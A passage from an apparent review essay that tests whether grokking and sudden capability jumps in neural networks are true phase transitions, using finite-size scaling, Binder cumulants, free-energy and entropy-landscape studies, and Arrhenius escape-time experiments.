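Batterman's argument is strongest at critical points, where fluctuations spread through the whole sample. A mean-field theory, which ignores fluctuations, predicts that a magnet's magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance below the critical temperature, an exponent of 0.5, but the measured exponent is about 0.325. Batterman accepts that, away from critical points, physicists can estimate the error that the infinite limit introduces, and that finite systems may in some sense approximate a first-order transition. Boiling is a first-order transition, so his objection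 has less force against people who compare capability jumps to boiling.

Batterman also points out that the order of the limits matters. Physicists get a singularity if they take the size to infinity first and then approach the critical temperature, but not if they approach it at a fixed size. In practice, this means extrapolating to infinite size at each value of the control parameter and then looking for a kink in the extrapolated curve.

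The philosopher Paul Mainwood gives the most practical answer, which Butterfield (2011) endorses in *Less is Different*. He proposes that a finite system has a phase transition if its free energy becomes non-analytic in the limit of infinite size. This would count even four spins on a square, so one can add that the system must be large enough or its free energy must have a steep enough slope. "Large enough" is vague, but so is "boil", and the proposal allows the finite amount of water in a kettle to have a phase transition when it boils.

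Under Mainwood's proposal, whether a finite system has a phase transition depends on which larger systems we compare it with. A block of 10 × 10 Ising spins belongs to a series of ever larger squares, whose infinite limit has a phase transition. It also belongs to a series of ever longer strips 10 spins wide, whose infinite limit has none, for the same reason that a single chain of spins has none. For water, the natural choice is a larger volume at the same density, but for a language model there are many choices, including wider layers, more layers, more text and harder tasks. Butterfield notes that even in physics, most systems have no well-defined infinite limit.

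Callender can take the second proposition for granted and revise the definition to fit it because everyone agrees that water boils, but for networks that proposition is in dispute. The example of the kettle shows that being finite does not disqualify a network. The network must still belong to a series in which the change gets steadily sharper, as it does in ever larger bodies of water.

### What should go to infinity

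In the two-layer theory of Rubin and colleagues, widening a network without changing anything else moves it further from the transition, even though the number of neurons in each layer looks like the closest counterpart to the number of molecules. Their exact result requires the width, the number of inputs and the amount of data to grow together.

The amount of data alone cannot serve as the system size either, because adding examples moves a network of fixed size past the switch between two solutions but does not make the switch sharper.

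Another candidate is the size of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. A larger task gives the network more to learn, and an experimenter can enlarge it by a simple rule. But the task is not part of the network, and if it grows while the network stays the same, the network will eventually be too small for it.

Sequence length is the natural size for the different question of whether a trained model's text has phases, because tokens can then be treated as spins. Sequence length can mislead as a measure of task size, because exact-match scores rise more steeply for longer answers even when the tokens are independent.

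The perceptron in the previous section avoids these problems because its numbers of weights and training examples grow together at a fixed ratio, and that ratio is the control parameter.

### When size is the horizontal axis

A plot of capability against the number of parameters puts the size of the system on the axis where a control parameter, such as temperature, should be. For water, this would be like plotting density against the number of molecules at a fixed temperature. The density might vary for very small samples, but it would level off as they grew. A large pot of water at 20 °C is no closer to boiling than a small one. Each point on the capability plot is a different finite system, and none of these systems can have a singular free energy.

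A physical system can still change its behaviour as it grows, as in the finite-size crossover that Butterfield describes near a critical point. A sample behaves as if it were infinite while it is much larger than its correlation length, the typical distance over which its parts are correlated. When the two are comparable, the apparent singularities become tall but finite peaks. A sample that grew past its correlation length would therefore change its behaviour, but smoothly. Some capability jumps could be changes of this kind.

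A plot against the number of parameters can reveal a phase transition if the task grows too. Suppose that a task has size M and that a network needs about M parameters to do it. The control parameter is then the ratio r = N/M, where N is the network's number of parameters. If the network behaves like the two-state system from the first section, with M as the size, its probability of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−M(r − 1)))

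Success rises from 10 to 90 per cent as r increases by 0.22 when M = 20, and by 0.0022 when M = 2,000. Both increases amount to 4.4 extra parameters, so the rise becomes sharper only relative to the network's size. If N and M both go to infinity, the curve becomes a step at r = 1. A researcher who tests a single task cannot tell whether a larger task would produce a sharper curve.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition are a single curve of this kind. The number of training tokens per parameter also changes along the curve, because all the models trained on 300 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model had about 23 tokens per parameter, and the 175-billion-parameter model had 1.7. A better test would use sums of, say, three, six, 12 and 24 digits, with a range of model sizes for each and a fixed number of tokens per parameter. It would show whether the rise takes up a smaller fraction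 of the critical model size as the sums get longer. The test would also need a measure other than exact match, and it would have to find how many parameters each extra digit requires, since nobody knows that in advance.

### Extrapolating from finite sizes

Physicists use finite-size scaling to test for a transition in finite samples. Near a continuous transition, the correlation length grows as t^(−ν), where t is the distance from the critical temperature and the exponent ν depends on the kind of system. A sample of side L cannot contain correlations longer than L, so it stops behaving like an infinite sample when the correlation length reaches about L. The transition is therefore rounded over a temperature range proportional to L^(−1/ν). In the two-dimensional Ising model ν is 1, so doubling the side of the lattice halves this range.

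Another test is how the peak of the susceptibility changes with system size. For a magnet, the susceptibility is the slope of the magnetisation against the applied field, and it equals the number of spins times the variance of the average spin. At a continuous transition, its peak grows as a power of L. In the two-dimensional Ising model the power is 7/4, so doubling the side multiplies the peak by about 3.4. As in the quark simulations of the first section, growth in proportion to the volume indicates a first-order transition, and a peak that levels off indicates a crossover.

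The physicist Kurt Binder introduced a third measure in 1981. If m is the average spin and angle brackets denote an average over many snapshots of the magnet, the Binder cumulant is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

As the magnet grows, U approaches 0 above the critical temperature, where the spins are disordered and m follows a bell curve centred on zero. Below the critical temperature, the spins align, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, and U approaches 2/3. At the critical temperature, U hardly depends on size, so the curves of U against temperature for different sizes cross there.

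U can fall below zero at a first-order transition. If a fraction q of the snapshots have aligned spins, with m = ±m₀, and the others have m = 0, then U = 1 − 1/(3q), which is negative when q is less than a third.

### A finite-size test of grokking

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied these tests to grokking. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to add two numbers modulo a prime p. They kept the network at two layers and a width of 128, and treated p as the size of the system. They chose p over width, depth or the number of parameters because changing any of those changes the kind of model, whereas increasing p gives a larger task of the same kind. The control parameter was f, the fraction of the p² possible sums that were included in the training set.

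To compute their order parameter, the researchers recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer on sums outside the training set and found the five directions in which it varied most. They then took the logarithm of the variance along those five directions divided by the variance along all the others. This log ratio is low when the activity is spread over many directions and high when a few dominate. Earlier studies had found that networks that grok modular addition come to represent numbers with a few regular waves, so the log ratio should rise when a network groks. For each run, the researchers averaged the log ratio over the last 40 checkpoints, which cover 1,000 training steps.

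The main experiment used 50 seeds for each combination of 13 primes p and 10 training fractions f, or 6,500 runs. As p increased, the log ratio rose more steeply with f. The cumulant curves for different primes crossed near f = 0.39, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size.

Bi and colleagues then tested whether the peak susceptibility levels off as the prime p grows. They fitted the peak heights with two formulas: a power of p, which keeps growing, and a multiple of 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs accuracy against the number of free parameters. The power law's AIC was better by 11.4. Both formulas have two free parameters, so with one peak per prime, this difference means the levelling-off formula left about 2.4 times as much squared error.

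A second experiment added 3,300 runs concentrated around the crossing. It used six primes, including two larger than any in the first experiment. The crossings were closer together, and the power law fit better by 16.8, meaning the alternative had about 16 times as much squared error.

| | Main experiment | Near the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
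| Fraction at which the curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the main experiment, with the power law ahead by 9.2 and 8.7. In an earlier version of the analysis, the crossings were at 0.411 for addition, 0.465 for subtraction and 0.431 for multiplication. Addition and multiplication should be close because, apart from products involving zero, multiplication modulo p is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabelled.

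### First-order or continuous

The tests disagree about the order of the transition. In the main experiment, the cumulant's minimum extrapolated to about zero, which weakly favours a continuous transition. In the second experiment, the minimum became negative at the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67, as it might at a first-order transition. The cumulant would have that value (1 − 1/0.6) if a fifth of the runs had a high log ratio and the rest had a log ratio of zero. Yet the values from the 50 seeds formed a single peak in every condition that Bi and colleagues checked near the crossing. The researchers therefore leave the order unresolved.

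The single peak does not rule out a first-order transition. One of the two tests for separate groups requires groups of similar size, so it could miss a group containing only a fifth of the runs. The two phases might also coexist inside each network. In the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe, some neurons have specialised and others have not. If every network had a similar fraction of specialised neurons, the values of a whole-network measure would form one peak across seeds.

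However, a negative cumulant is weak evidence for two phases, because a few runs with extreme values can also make the cumulant negative. Bi and colleagues say that the order of the transition should be left unresolved if removing those extremes weakens the effect. The extrapolation also depends heavily on the two largest primes.

### How strong the evidence is

The main doubt is whether p can represent the size of the system. At a training fraction of 0.4, the training set grows from about 1,100 sums at p = 53 to 63,000 at p = 397, while the network stays the same. The number of examples per weight therefore rises 56-fold, whereas in the perceptron it stays fixed. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed width could become the bottleneck for much larger p, and they do not claim to have taken a true thermodynamic limit. Widening the network as p grew would bring the experiment closer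 to the physical case.

Bi and colleagues also tested only one smooth alternative, 1 − e^(−bp). This formula rises fastest at the start and then slows, so it cannot describe a peak that grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Such a crossover could look like a power law over a limited range of sizes, and the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest. They describe their comparison as a test against a simple alternative, not every possible crossover.

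Their susceptibility is the variance multiplied by the number of seeds, which is always 50, whereas a magnet's is the variance multiplied by the number of spins. At a first-order transition between two fixed values, the variance alone levels off at a quarter of the squared jump, and only the version multiplied by size keeps growing, so levelling off in their measure would not have proved a crossover. Growth in the variance alone would be strong evidence of a transition if the log ratio kept the same range at every size. But the log ratio has no upper limit, and some of the growth may reflect larger values at larger primes.

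The cumulant, U, has a related weakness because it depends on where zero is set, and a log ratio has no natural zero like the one that up-down symmetry gives a magnet at m = 0. When the log ratio's average, μ, is well above its spread, s, U is about 2/3 − (4/3)(s/μ)², so adding a constant to every value changes U and can move the crossing. Bi and colleagues partly checked this by changing the number of leading directions. Using three instead of five gave consistent crossings, but using ten weakened the separation at large sizes. They also calculated the crossing fraction from a main group of crossings, excluding outliers.

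If the transition were continuous, the curves for different primes should coincide when rescaled with the same exponents. Bi and colleagues could not find stable exponents, and their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared. They also do not define a free energy, the first item on the checklist.

Even so, the result is much stronger evidence than a steep curve at one size, because the test could have failed. As size increased, the curves sharpened, the crossings did not drift and the susceptibility did not level off. In this one task, over a modest range of sizes, grokking behaves like a finite system with a phase transition.

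### Two peaks across seeds

In other tasks, training runs do split into two groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues, studied such splits. In one task, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints about each digit's position, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Each model size was trained with 200 different random seeds. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

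At a certain width or depth, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent rose much more gradually. A developer who trained one network at each size would probably get a score close to the most common one each time, and so see a jump. In a counting task with 250 seeds at each size, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose score jumped between two sizes and another whose score rose almost in a straight line.

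They checked whether exact-match scoring caused the split. For each answer, they measured the loss on the token that the network predicted worst, which varies continuously as the network improves. The addition runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring alone is unlikely to have caused the split.

In the addition task, the second group, made up of successful runs, first appeared when the networks reached three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. The group then grew more gradually, and success became the usual outcome at larger sizes. Similarly, in the three-weight network of the previous section, a second minimum appears before it becomes the lower of the two. But depth increases in whole layers, so an abrupt change between two and three layers cannot show whether there is a singularity.

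Training larger models from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba, and randomised the final attention layer and the output layer. They trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 restarts for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, most of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. At 10 per cent, one group scored near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around 25 per cent or higher.

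The distribution of loss on the correct answers also had two peaks at the 10 per cent mixture. A statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 of seeing such a clear split if the distribution had only one peak. The distribution of ordinary training loss had one smooth peak. Models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached about 25 per cent or more on the same mixture.

These models split mainly by whether they answer in the required format. Guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so a score near zero means the model did not produce a valid multiple-choice answer. The 80 restarts shared all their weights outside the randomised layers, so they may not show how fully independent training runs would vary.

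Another experiment comes closer to what physicists would expect at a first-order transition. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one, as English does. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. The scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70 per cent. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but a few scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The larger networks thus fell into more distinct groups, much as two phases become more distinct in a larger sample.

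### Why two peaks do not establish coexistence

At a first-order transition, a finite system also shows two peaks, one for each phase, but the range of the control parameter in which both are visible narrows as the system grows. Zhao and colleagues found that the probability of success changes gradually with model size, but model size was also their control parameter. Because they did not enlarge the network and the task together, their results do not show whether the range would narrow. A small system with two stable states can have two peaks even if no phase transition would appear as the system grew.

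The peaks may also have the wrong relative heights. In equilibrium, the share of each phase depends on its free energy, but the share of seeds that reach each solution may depend mostly on where the runs start. Balls released along a ridge roll into the valley on their side, even if the other valley is much deeper. Similarly, 60 successes in 80 runs could mean that most starting points lead to the successful solution, whatever its free energy.

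Even a continuous score can have two peaks when the runs form a single group. Suppose the log odds of a correct answer follow one bell curve across seeds, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. When we convert the log odds to percentages, most runs are near 0 or 100, and the distribution has two peaks. The loss is less prone to this because it keeps rising as a model gets worse, so the two peaks in the loss are better evidence of distinct groups than the two peaks in accuracy.

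These objections suggest two experiments on the addition task. Increasing the network width and the number of digits in a fixed ratio would show whether the mixed range narrows. Training the same networks for much longer would show whether any of them move from one group to the other. If some did, and the shares of the two groups settled at the same values from different starting points, they would be evidence about free energies and not just about where the runs began.

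## Whether equilibrium transitions describe a training run

A network's free energies describe where it would settle if training had long enough to explore the possible weights. Training usually stops before the network settles, and many of the sudden changes that researchers call phase transitions happen along the way. This difficulty came up in 2023, when Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, announced plans to study how structure develops in networks during training. In the announcement, Timaeus called it "established that phase transitions exist in neural network training".

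One reader objected that nobody had established this outside toy models. Larger networks clearly have S-shaped loss curves, but the reader knew of none that involved a change in the minimum of some energy, as the physical definition requires. Murfet, whose research agenda Timaeus follows, replied by distinguishing two kinds of transition.

A Bayesian transition is a sudden shift of the posterior from one region of weights to another as the amount of data or some other setting varies. A training-time transition is a steep change along a single run as the number of steps grows. Murfet describes the run as lingering near one stationary point of the loss (a point where the slope is zero in every direction) and then moving quickly to another. Murfet regards Bayesian transitions as first-order transitions in the physicist's sense, but treats training-time transitions as a subject for dynamical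 systems theory. Murfet conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist. In February 2024, Timaeus wrote that its research had significantly reduced its uncertainty about whether structure forms in phase transitions.

The distinction matters because knowing the boiling point of water is not enough to predict how long a kettle will take to boil. In an ordinary training run, the data, the weight decay and the size of the network stay fixed, so the free energy of each region of weights also stays fixed, and only the network's position changes. An experimenter can hold water at 90 °C until it settles, but cannot hold a network at step 5,000 and let it settle there. The number of steps is therefore not a control parameter as the checklist defines it.

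Pretraining a language model is a partial exception. The model sees most of its text only once, so the amount of data it has learned from grows with the number of steps. A Bayesian transition could therefore appear during the run if the weights stay close to equilibrium as the data arrive.

### A steep curve from two weights

The reader suspected that many S-shaped curves have a simpler cause, which an earlier post called *Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves* had described. Some skills need several components, and improving one of them helps only to the extent that the others are already in place. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and the loss

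(1 − ab)²/2

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are small, neither grows quickly. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product s = ab follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The solution is a logistic curve. If a and b both start at 0.01, the product starts at 0.0001, reaches one half at time 4.6 and rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 2.2 units of time. The loss is still above 90 per cent of its starting value at time 3.1 but below 10 per cent by time 5.0. On a plot, the loss looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

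The network crosses no barrier, because its loss falls at every moment. It learns slowly at first because it starts near a saddle at a = b = 0, where the slope is zero. The minimum of the loss stays at ab = 1 and does not change at time 4.6. The example also has no noise, and with only two weights it has no large-system limit.

The same two-weight network does have an exact second-order phase transition, described in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, but it occurs as weight decay varies. A training run at fixed weight decay never crosses it, however steep the loss curve.

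A curve that sharpens with network size, on an axis of relative training time, is also not by itself evidence of a singularity in any free energy. Suppose that larger networks start with smaller weights, as they commonly do, so that the initial product is 1/N for a network of size N. The product reaches one half at time 4.6 when N is 10,000 and at time 9.2 when N is 100 million, but the rise takes 2.2 in both cases. As a fraction of the delay, the rise shrinks from 48 to 24 per cent, and it would approach zero as N went to infinity.

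When there are several features to learn, the same mechanism makes the loss fall in steps. If the target for the product is η instead of 1, the product's growth rate becomes 2s(η − s). A feature of strength 1 is then half learned at time 4.6 and one of strength 0.5 at time 8.5, so their combined loss falls in two steps. Researchers have long known that deep linear networks learn strong features before weak ones in this way, and some call the process saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Murfet and the reader agreed that simple S-curves like these are training-time transitions. The reader asked that people who write "phase transition" say whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise.

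### Polygons in the posterior and in training

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and three colleagues looked for both kinds of transition in one small network. The network takes six numbers, only one of which is non-zero, compresses them to two, and is trained to reconstruct the original six. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and the arrows interfere with one another because there are six of them in only two dimensions.

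The good solutions are regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and leaves out the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. A variant of the pentagon always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the input it leaves out. Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and the learning coefficient, λ, of each solution.

| Solution | Learning coefficient, λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
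| Pentagon with a constant guess | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a bias. Fixing each one adds one half to λ.

Watanabe's free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 training examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at various dataset sizes, using ten datasets of each size, and sorted the samples by the polygon their arrows formed. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. This is good evidence that the formula can work well at moderate sample sizes, but its two main terms, loss and λ, would alone put the switch near 445. Adding an estimate of the constant terms moves the prediction to about 600.

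The switch is also gradual. If the pentagon and hexagon were the only competitors, the hexagon's share would rise from 10 to 90 per cent between about 480 and 720 examples, a range equal to 40 per cent of the critical number. The formula describes a transition of the right kind, but this network is too small to produce anything close to a singularity.

Chen and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Some runs started near a square, which made them more likely to pass through solutions with high loss, and another 400 started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. The loss curves had plateaus at the values calculated for the polygons, with sudden drops between them. They list eight kinds of move, including one from a variant of the square to the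 pentagon and one from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess.

Chen and colleagues never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. Yet the calculation that puts the switch at 600 examples favors the hexagon by more than 1,000 to one at 1,000 examples. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, which would make the move rare under SGD.

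Runs did move to the pentagon with a constant guess, even though loss and λ alone favour the plain pentagon until there are about 1,600 examples. At 1,000 examples, they favour it by about 30 to one. The constant terms could change those odds, but it seems likely that training made one move that the posterior disfavoured and failed to make another that the posterior strongly favoured.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that for every training-time transition there is some amount of data at which the posterior starts to put more probability on the destination than on the starting point. With enough data, this mainly requires the destination to have a lower loss and a higher λ. In the runs, the estimated λ rose at each drop in loss. A fuller analysis supported the hypothesis for six of the eight transitions and was inconclusive for two.

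Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not make the drops phase transitions. The posterior may shift from one region to another at an amount of data quite different from the amount in the run. Chen and colleagues also count cases where one region overtakes another in posterior probability while a third holds nearly all of it. The total free energy is close to that of the best region, so a swap between two inferior regions produces no kink in it. The hypothesis could explain why networks move from simple solutions to complicated ones both as data accumulate and as training goes on.

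### Predicting how long a change takes

Chemists have a theory of how long a system takes to leave one state for another. In the Arrhenius law, the average waiting time τ depends on the height of the barrier, ΔE, and the temperature, T:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

Here τ₀ is a constant that sets the basic timescale. A small increase in the barrier, or a small drop in temperature, can make the wait much longer. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) applies this picture to neural networks. It treats noisy gradient descent as a random walk, like that of molecules along the path of a chemical reaction, where both energy and entropy affect the outcome.

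*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether the time a network takes to grok grows exponentially with the change in Watanabe's free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. Their times followed the expected trend, but the free-energy change explained little of the variation between runs.

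A second experiment used 60 copies of the polygon network. This time the trend was opposite to the one expected, but it reversed under a cruder method of detecting transitions. Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

One would expect a weak relationship, since the Arrhenius law depends on the barrier between the two end states and not on their difference in free energy. That difference determines which state the system eventually settles in. At room temperature and pressure, diamond has a higher free energy than graphite, but it does not turn into graphite on any human timescale. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as an open problem. The analysis also had to leave out the 332 networks that never grokked. These may include the networks with the longest waits, so their absence could hide part of a real trend.

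### Mapping the volume of solutions

If grokking is a network's escape from a metastable state, there should be a barrier between memorising and generalising. Zhang, Shang and colleagues looked for this barrier directly in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained a one-layer transformer on three rules modulo 67, using half of the 4,489 possible questions. It grokked x + y and, after a longer delay, x² + y, but it never learned x³ + xy² + y.

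The researchers then measured entropy, which they define as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that produce a given training loss and test accuracy. They used Wang–Landau sampling because a random walk through the weights would spend nearly all its time among the vast number of settings with high loss.

1. Divide the possible combinations of training loss and test accuracy into bins, and give each bin an entropy estimate of zero.
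2. Let the weights move like particles, with momentum, friction and random jolts. Whenever the network is in a bin, raise that bin's estimate slightly.
3. Push the weights away from bins with high estimates and towards bins with low ones.
4. Reduce the size of the increases over time so that the estimates settle.

The walk tends to return to bins with large volumes, so their estimates have to rise further before the push away from them offsets this tendency. When the walk visits all bins equally often, the differences between the estimates match the true differences in entropy. If one bin has e¹⁰ times the volume of another, its estimate ends up 10 higher. For x + y, the method took 60 million updates, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.

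At a fixed training loss, all the settings have the same energy, so their free energies differ only through entropy. If memorising and generalising were two phases with a barrier between them, settings with intermediate accuracy would occupy less volume than either phase. Zhang and colleagues found no such dip in volume for either rule that the network grokked. They conclude that the memorising network is not metastable and that grokking is not a first-order phase transition, contrary to the theory of Rubin and colleagues.

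Grokking has instead been compared to the behaviour of glass. A liquid that cools quickly can solidify before its molecules form an orderly arrangement, and it then changes very slowly towards a more stable state. In the same way, the optimiser reduces the training loss so fast that the network memorises its examples. At low loss the gradients are tiny, so the network drifts only slowly towards the much larger volume of solutions that generalise.

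Two further experiments support this account. When the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights, a method already known to remove grokking, the network closely followed the states of highest entropy as its loss fell, like a liquid that cools slowly. They also built WanD, an optimiser that uses a simpler form of Wang–Landau sampling to explore more widely at low loss. With WanD, the network generalised after about 2,000 steps, much as it did with the standard optimiser AdamW, but with almost no delay after fitting the training data. The delay therefore depends on how the optimiser moves through the landscape as well as on the landscape itself. Zhang and colleagues have tested WanD only on arithmetic, and it becomes unstable as the network approaches generalisation.

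The missing dip is fairly strong evidence that this network does not have to cross an entropy barrier to grok, but a map with only two coordinates can hide a barrier along some other direction in the weights. The experiment also used only one modulus. At a first-order transition the dip deepens as the system grows, so a small system might show very little dip.

Their second argument is weaker. For each training loss, they found the test accuracy with the highest entropy, and at low loss this accuracy changed continuously. They take this to rule out a first-order transition, at which an order parameter has to jump. But training loss corresponds to energy, not temperature. Heating a mixture of ice and water at 0 °C raises the melted fraction smoothly as energy goes in, even though melting is a first-order transition. The fraction jumps only when plotted against temperature. The network's average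 output also doesn't jump in the transition that Rubin and colleagues derive. Yallup's search for two peaks in the distribution of training loss would be a more direct check.

Zhang and colleagues say that their disagreement with Rubin and colleagues probably comes from the difference in architecture and data. They have not measured any of the quantities physicists use to identify a glass, and they leave this to future work. Their results are stronger evidence that grokking is slow relaxation than that it is specifically glassy.

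Slow relaxation also complicates the finite-size evidence from Bi and colleagues, who measured their networks over the last 1,000 steps of training. If networks with fewer examples take longer to grok, training may have ended before some of those below the crossing could do so. Longer runs would show whether the crossing moves.

### Trapping a network on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, defend the barrier explanation. They study a linear network with 170 parameters and two hidden layers that has to learn two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. As in the deep linear networks of Ladewig and colleagues, each feature has its own first-order transition as weight decay varies. Near that transition, a network can stay trapped in a state where it hasn't learned the feature.

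The researchers used this to try to get a network stuck without the weaker of two features. They first trained it with weight decay just strong enough to make it lose that feature. They then reduced the weight decay to a level at which, by their calculation, having both features is better, and continued training. For comparison, they trained networks from random weights at the same final weight decay.

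| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Trapped with one feature | About 5,500 epochs |
| Trapped with neither feature | More than 10,000 epochs, in two stages |

This is hysteresis in a training run, because the data, the network and the weight decay are the same in all three cases and only the starting point differs. The trapped networks also learned abruptly when they escaped, as in grokking.

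Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the escapes to the noise in SGD, which comes from using a random batch at each step. This noise acts like a temperature proportional to the learning rate (the size of the steps) divided by the batch size. If the escapes follow the Arrhenius law, the logarithm of the escape time should rise linearly with the inverse of the learning rate. They measured escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, averaging 50 runs at each. A straight line explained 99.1 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.991).

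That number is limited evidence for the Arrhenius law, because smaller steps slow down any kind of training, including the two-weight example, which has no barrier. If escape times were simply inversely proportional to the learning rate, a straight line through the same five points on the same plot would still have an R² of 0.91. The measured fit is better, which favours the Arrhenius law, but five points are too few to settle the question. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would be a cleaner test, because it changes the noise but not the step size.

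The size of the barrier is also in doubt, so the measured times are firmer evidence than the calculated barriers. The slope of the fitted line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculate along the easiest route out of the trap. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in which the weights can move. But in their formula that correction is proportional to the temperature, so dividing it by the temperature leaves a constant, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Two of their main equations also differ by a factor of three, the number of layers of weights. They give the weight decay in the main experiment as 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a caption.

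A greater limitation is that Ersoy and Wiesner had to trap the network deliberately. When it started from random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs, so it never got trapped in ordinary training. But grokking happens in networks that start from random weights. The experiment shows that a barrier can cause a long delay and a sudden change, but it doesn't show that one causes the delay in grokking.

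Ersoy and Wiesner come closer to ordinary grokking in a version with only 25 training examples. The trapped network's training error fell to a plateau, with its test error higher. After about 1,500 epochs, the test error dropped sharply towards the training error. A linear network cannot memorise noisy data, so the training error never approached zero. They conclude that memorisation may not be essential to grokking. But the stated batch size, 64, was larger than the training set. Unless the program drew some examples repeatedly, each step used the whole training set and there was no batch noise to push the network over a barrier. The delay may be due more to a slow start near a flat region, as in the two-weight example.

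### Whether the two results conflict

Ersoy and Wiesner present their account as an alternative to glassy relaxation, but the two experiments measured different things.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Ersoy and Wiesner |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer | Linear network with 170 parameters |
| Task | Arithmetic modulo 67 | Two linear features |
| Start of the delayed runs | Random weights | A deliberate trap |
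| Batch noise in training | None | Present in the main experiment |
| Energy | Training loss, with limits on the weights | Training loss plus a penalty on the weights |
| Evidence about a barrier | No dip in entropy | Hysteresis and escape times |

The choice of energy is especially important because a barrier can depend on weight decay. In the linear network, weight decay creates the barrier around zero weights, as in Ziyin and Ueda's three-weight example. Without the weight-decay penalty, the same point is flat and there is no barrier. Zhang and colleagues used weight decay in the training runs that grokked but left the penalty out of their map, so the map would not show a barrier caused by weight decay. Adding the penalty to the energy would allow such a barrier to appear, and running the same method on the linear network would show whether it can detect a barrier in a system that has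 one.

The measurements do not contradict each other, but the findings offer competing explanations of grokking in arithmetic. The runs by Zhang and colleagues count against escape by batch noise, because they computed each step from the entire training set, which makes the effective temperature zero in Ersoy and Wiesner's theory. At zero temperature, a network in a metastable state would stay there forever, yet the transformer grokked. Batch noise therefore cannot have ended the delay in those runs, though AdamW is sometimes unstable and this could have provided the necessary push.

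Repeating a run many times from the same memorising weights, changing only the random batches, would help to separate the two explanations. If the network has to cross a high barrier, its chance of crossing in the next epoch is the same after 5,000 epochs as after 50, so the standard deviation of the waiting times would be about equal to their mean. If it drifts slowly downhill instead, most runs would reach the generalising solution at similar times.

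Researchers are still proposing other explanations for grokking. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) attributes it to self-organised criticality, in which a system reaches a critical point without anyone tuning a control parameter. Physicists have proposed the same mechanism for earthquakes.

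## Whether internal organisation changes when a capability appears

Krakauer and colleagues mainly require that a jump in a score come with a reorganisation inside the network that allows the network to be described more simply. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such changes by examining the same network at many points in training. In the most informative studies, they also remove the structure they find, or add it early, to test whether it causes the jump or only appears alongside it.

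### Induction heads

A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token in a text, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the highest weights. An induction head uses this to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the latest word is "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Dursley". An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each token about the one before it. This lets the induction head find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs".

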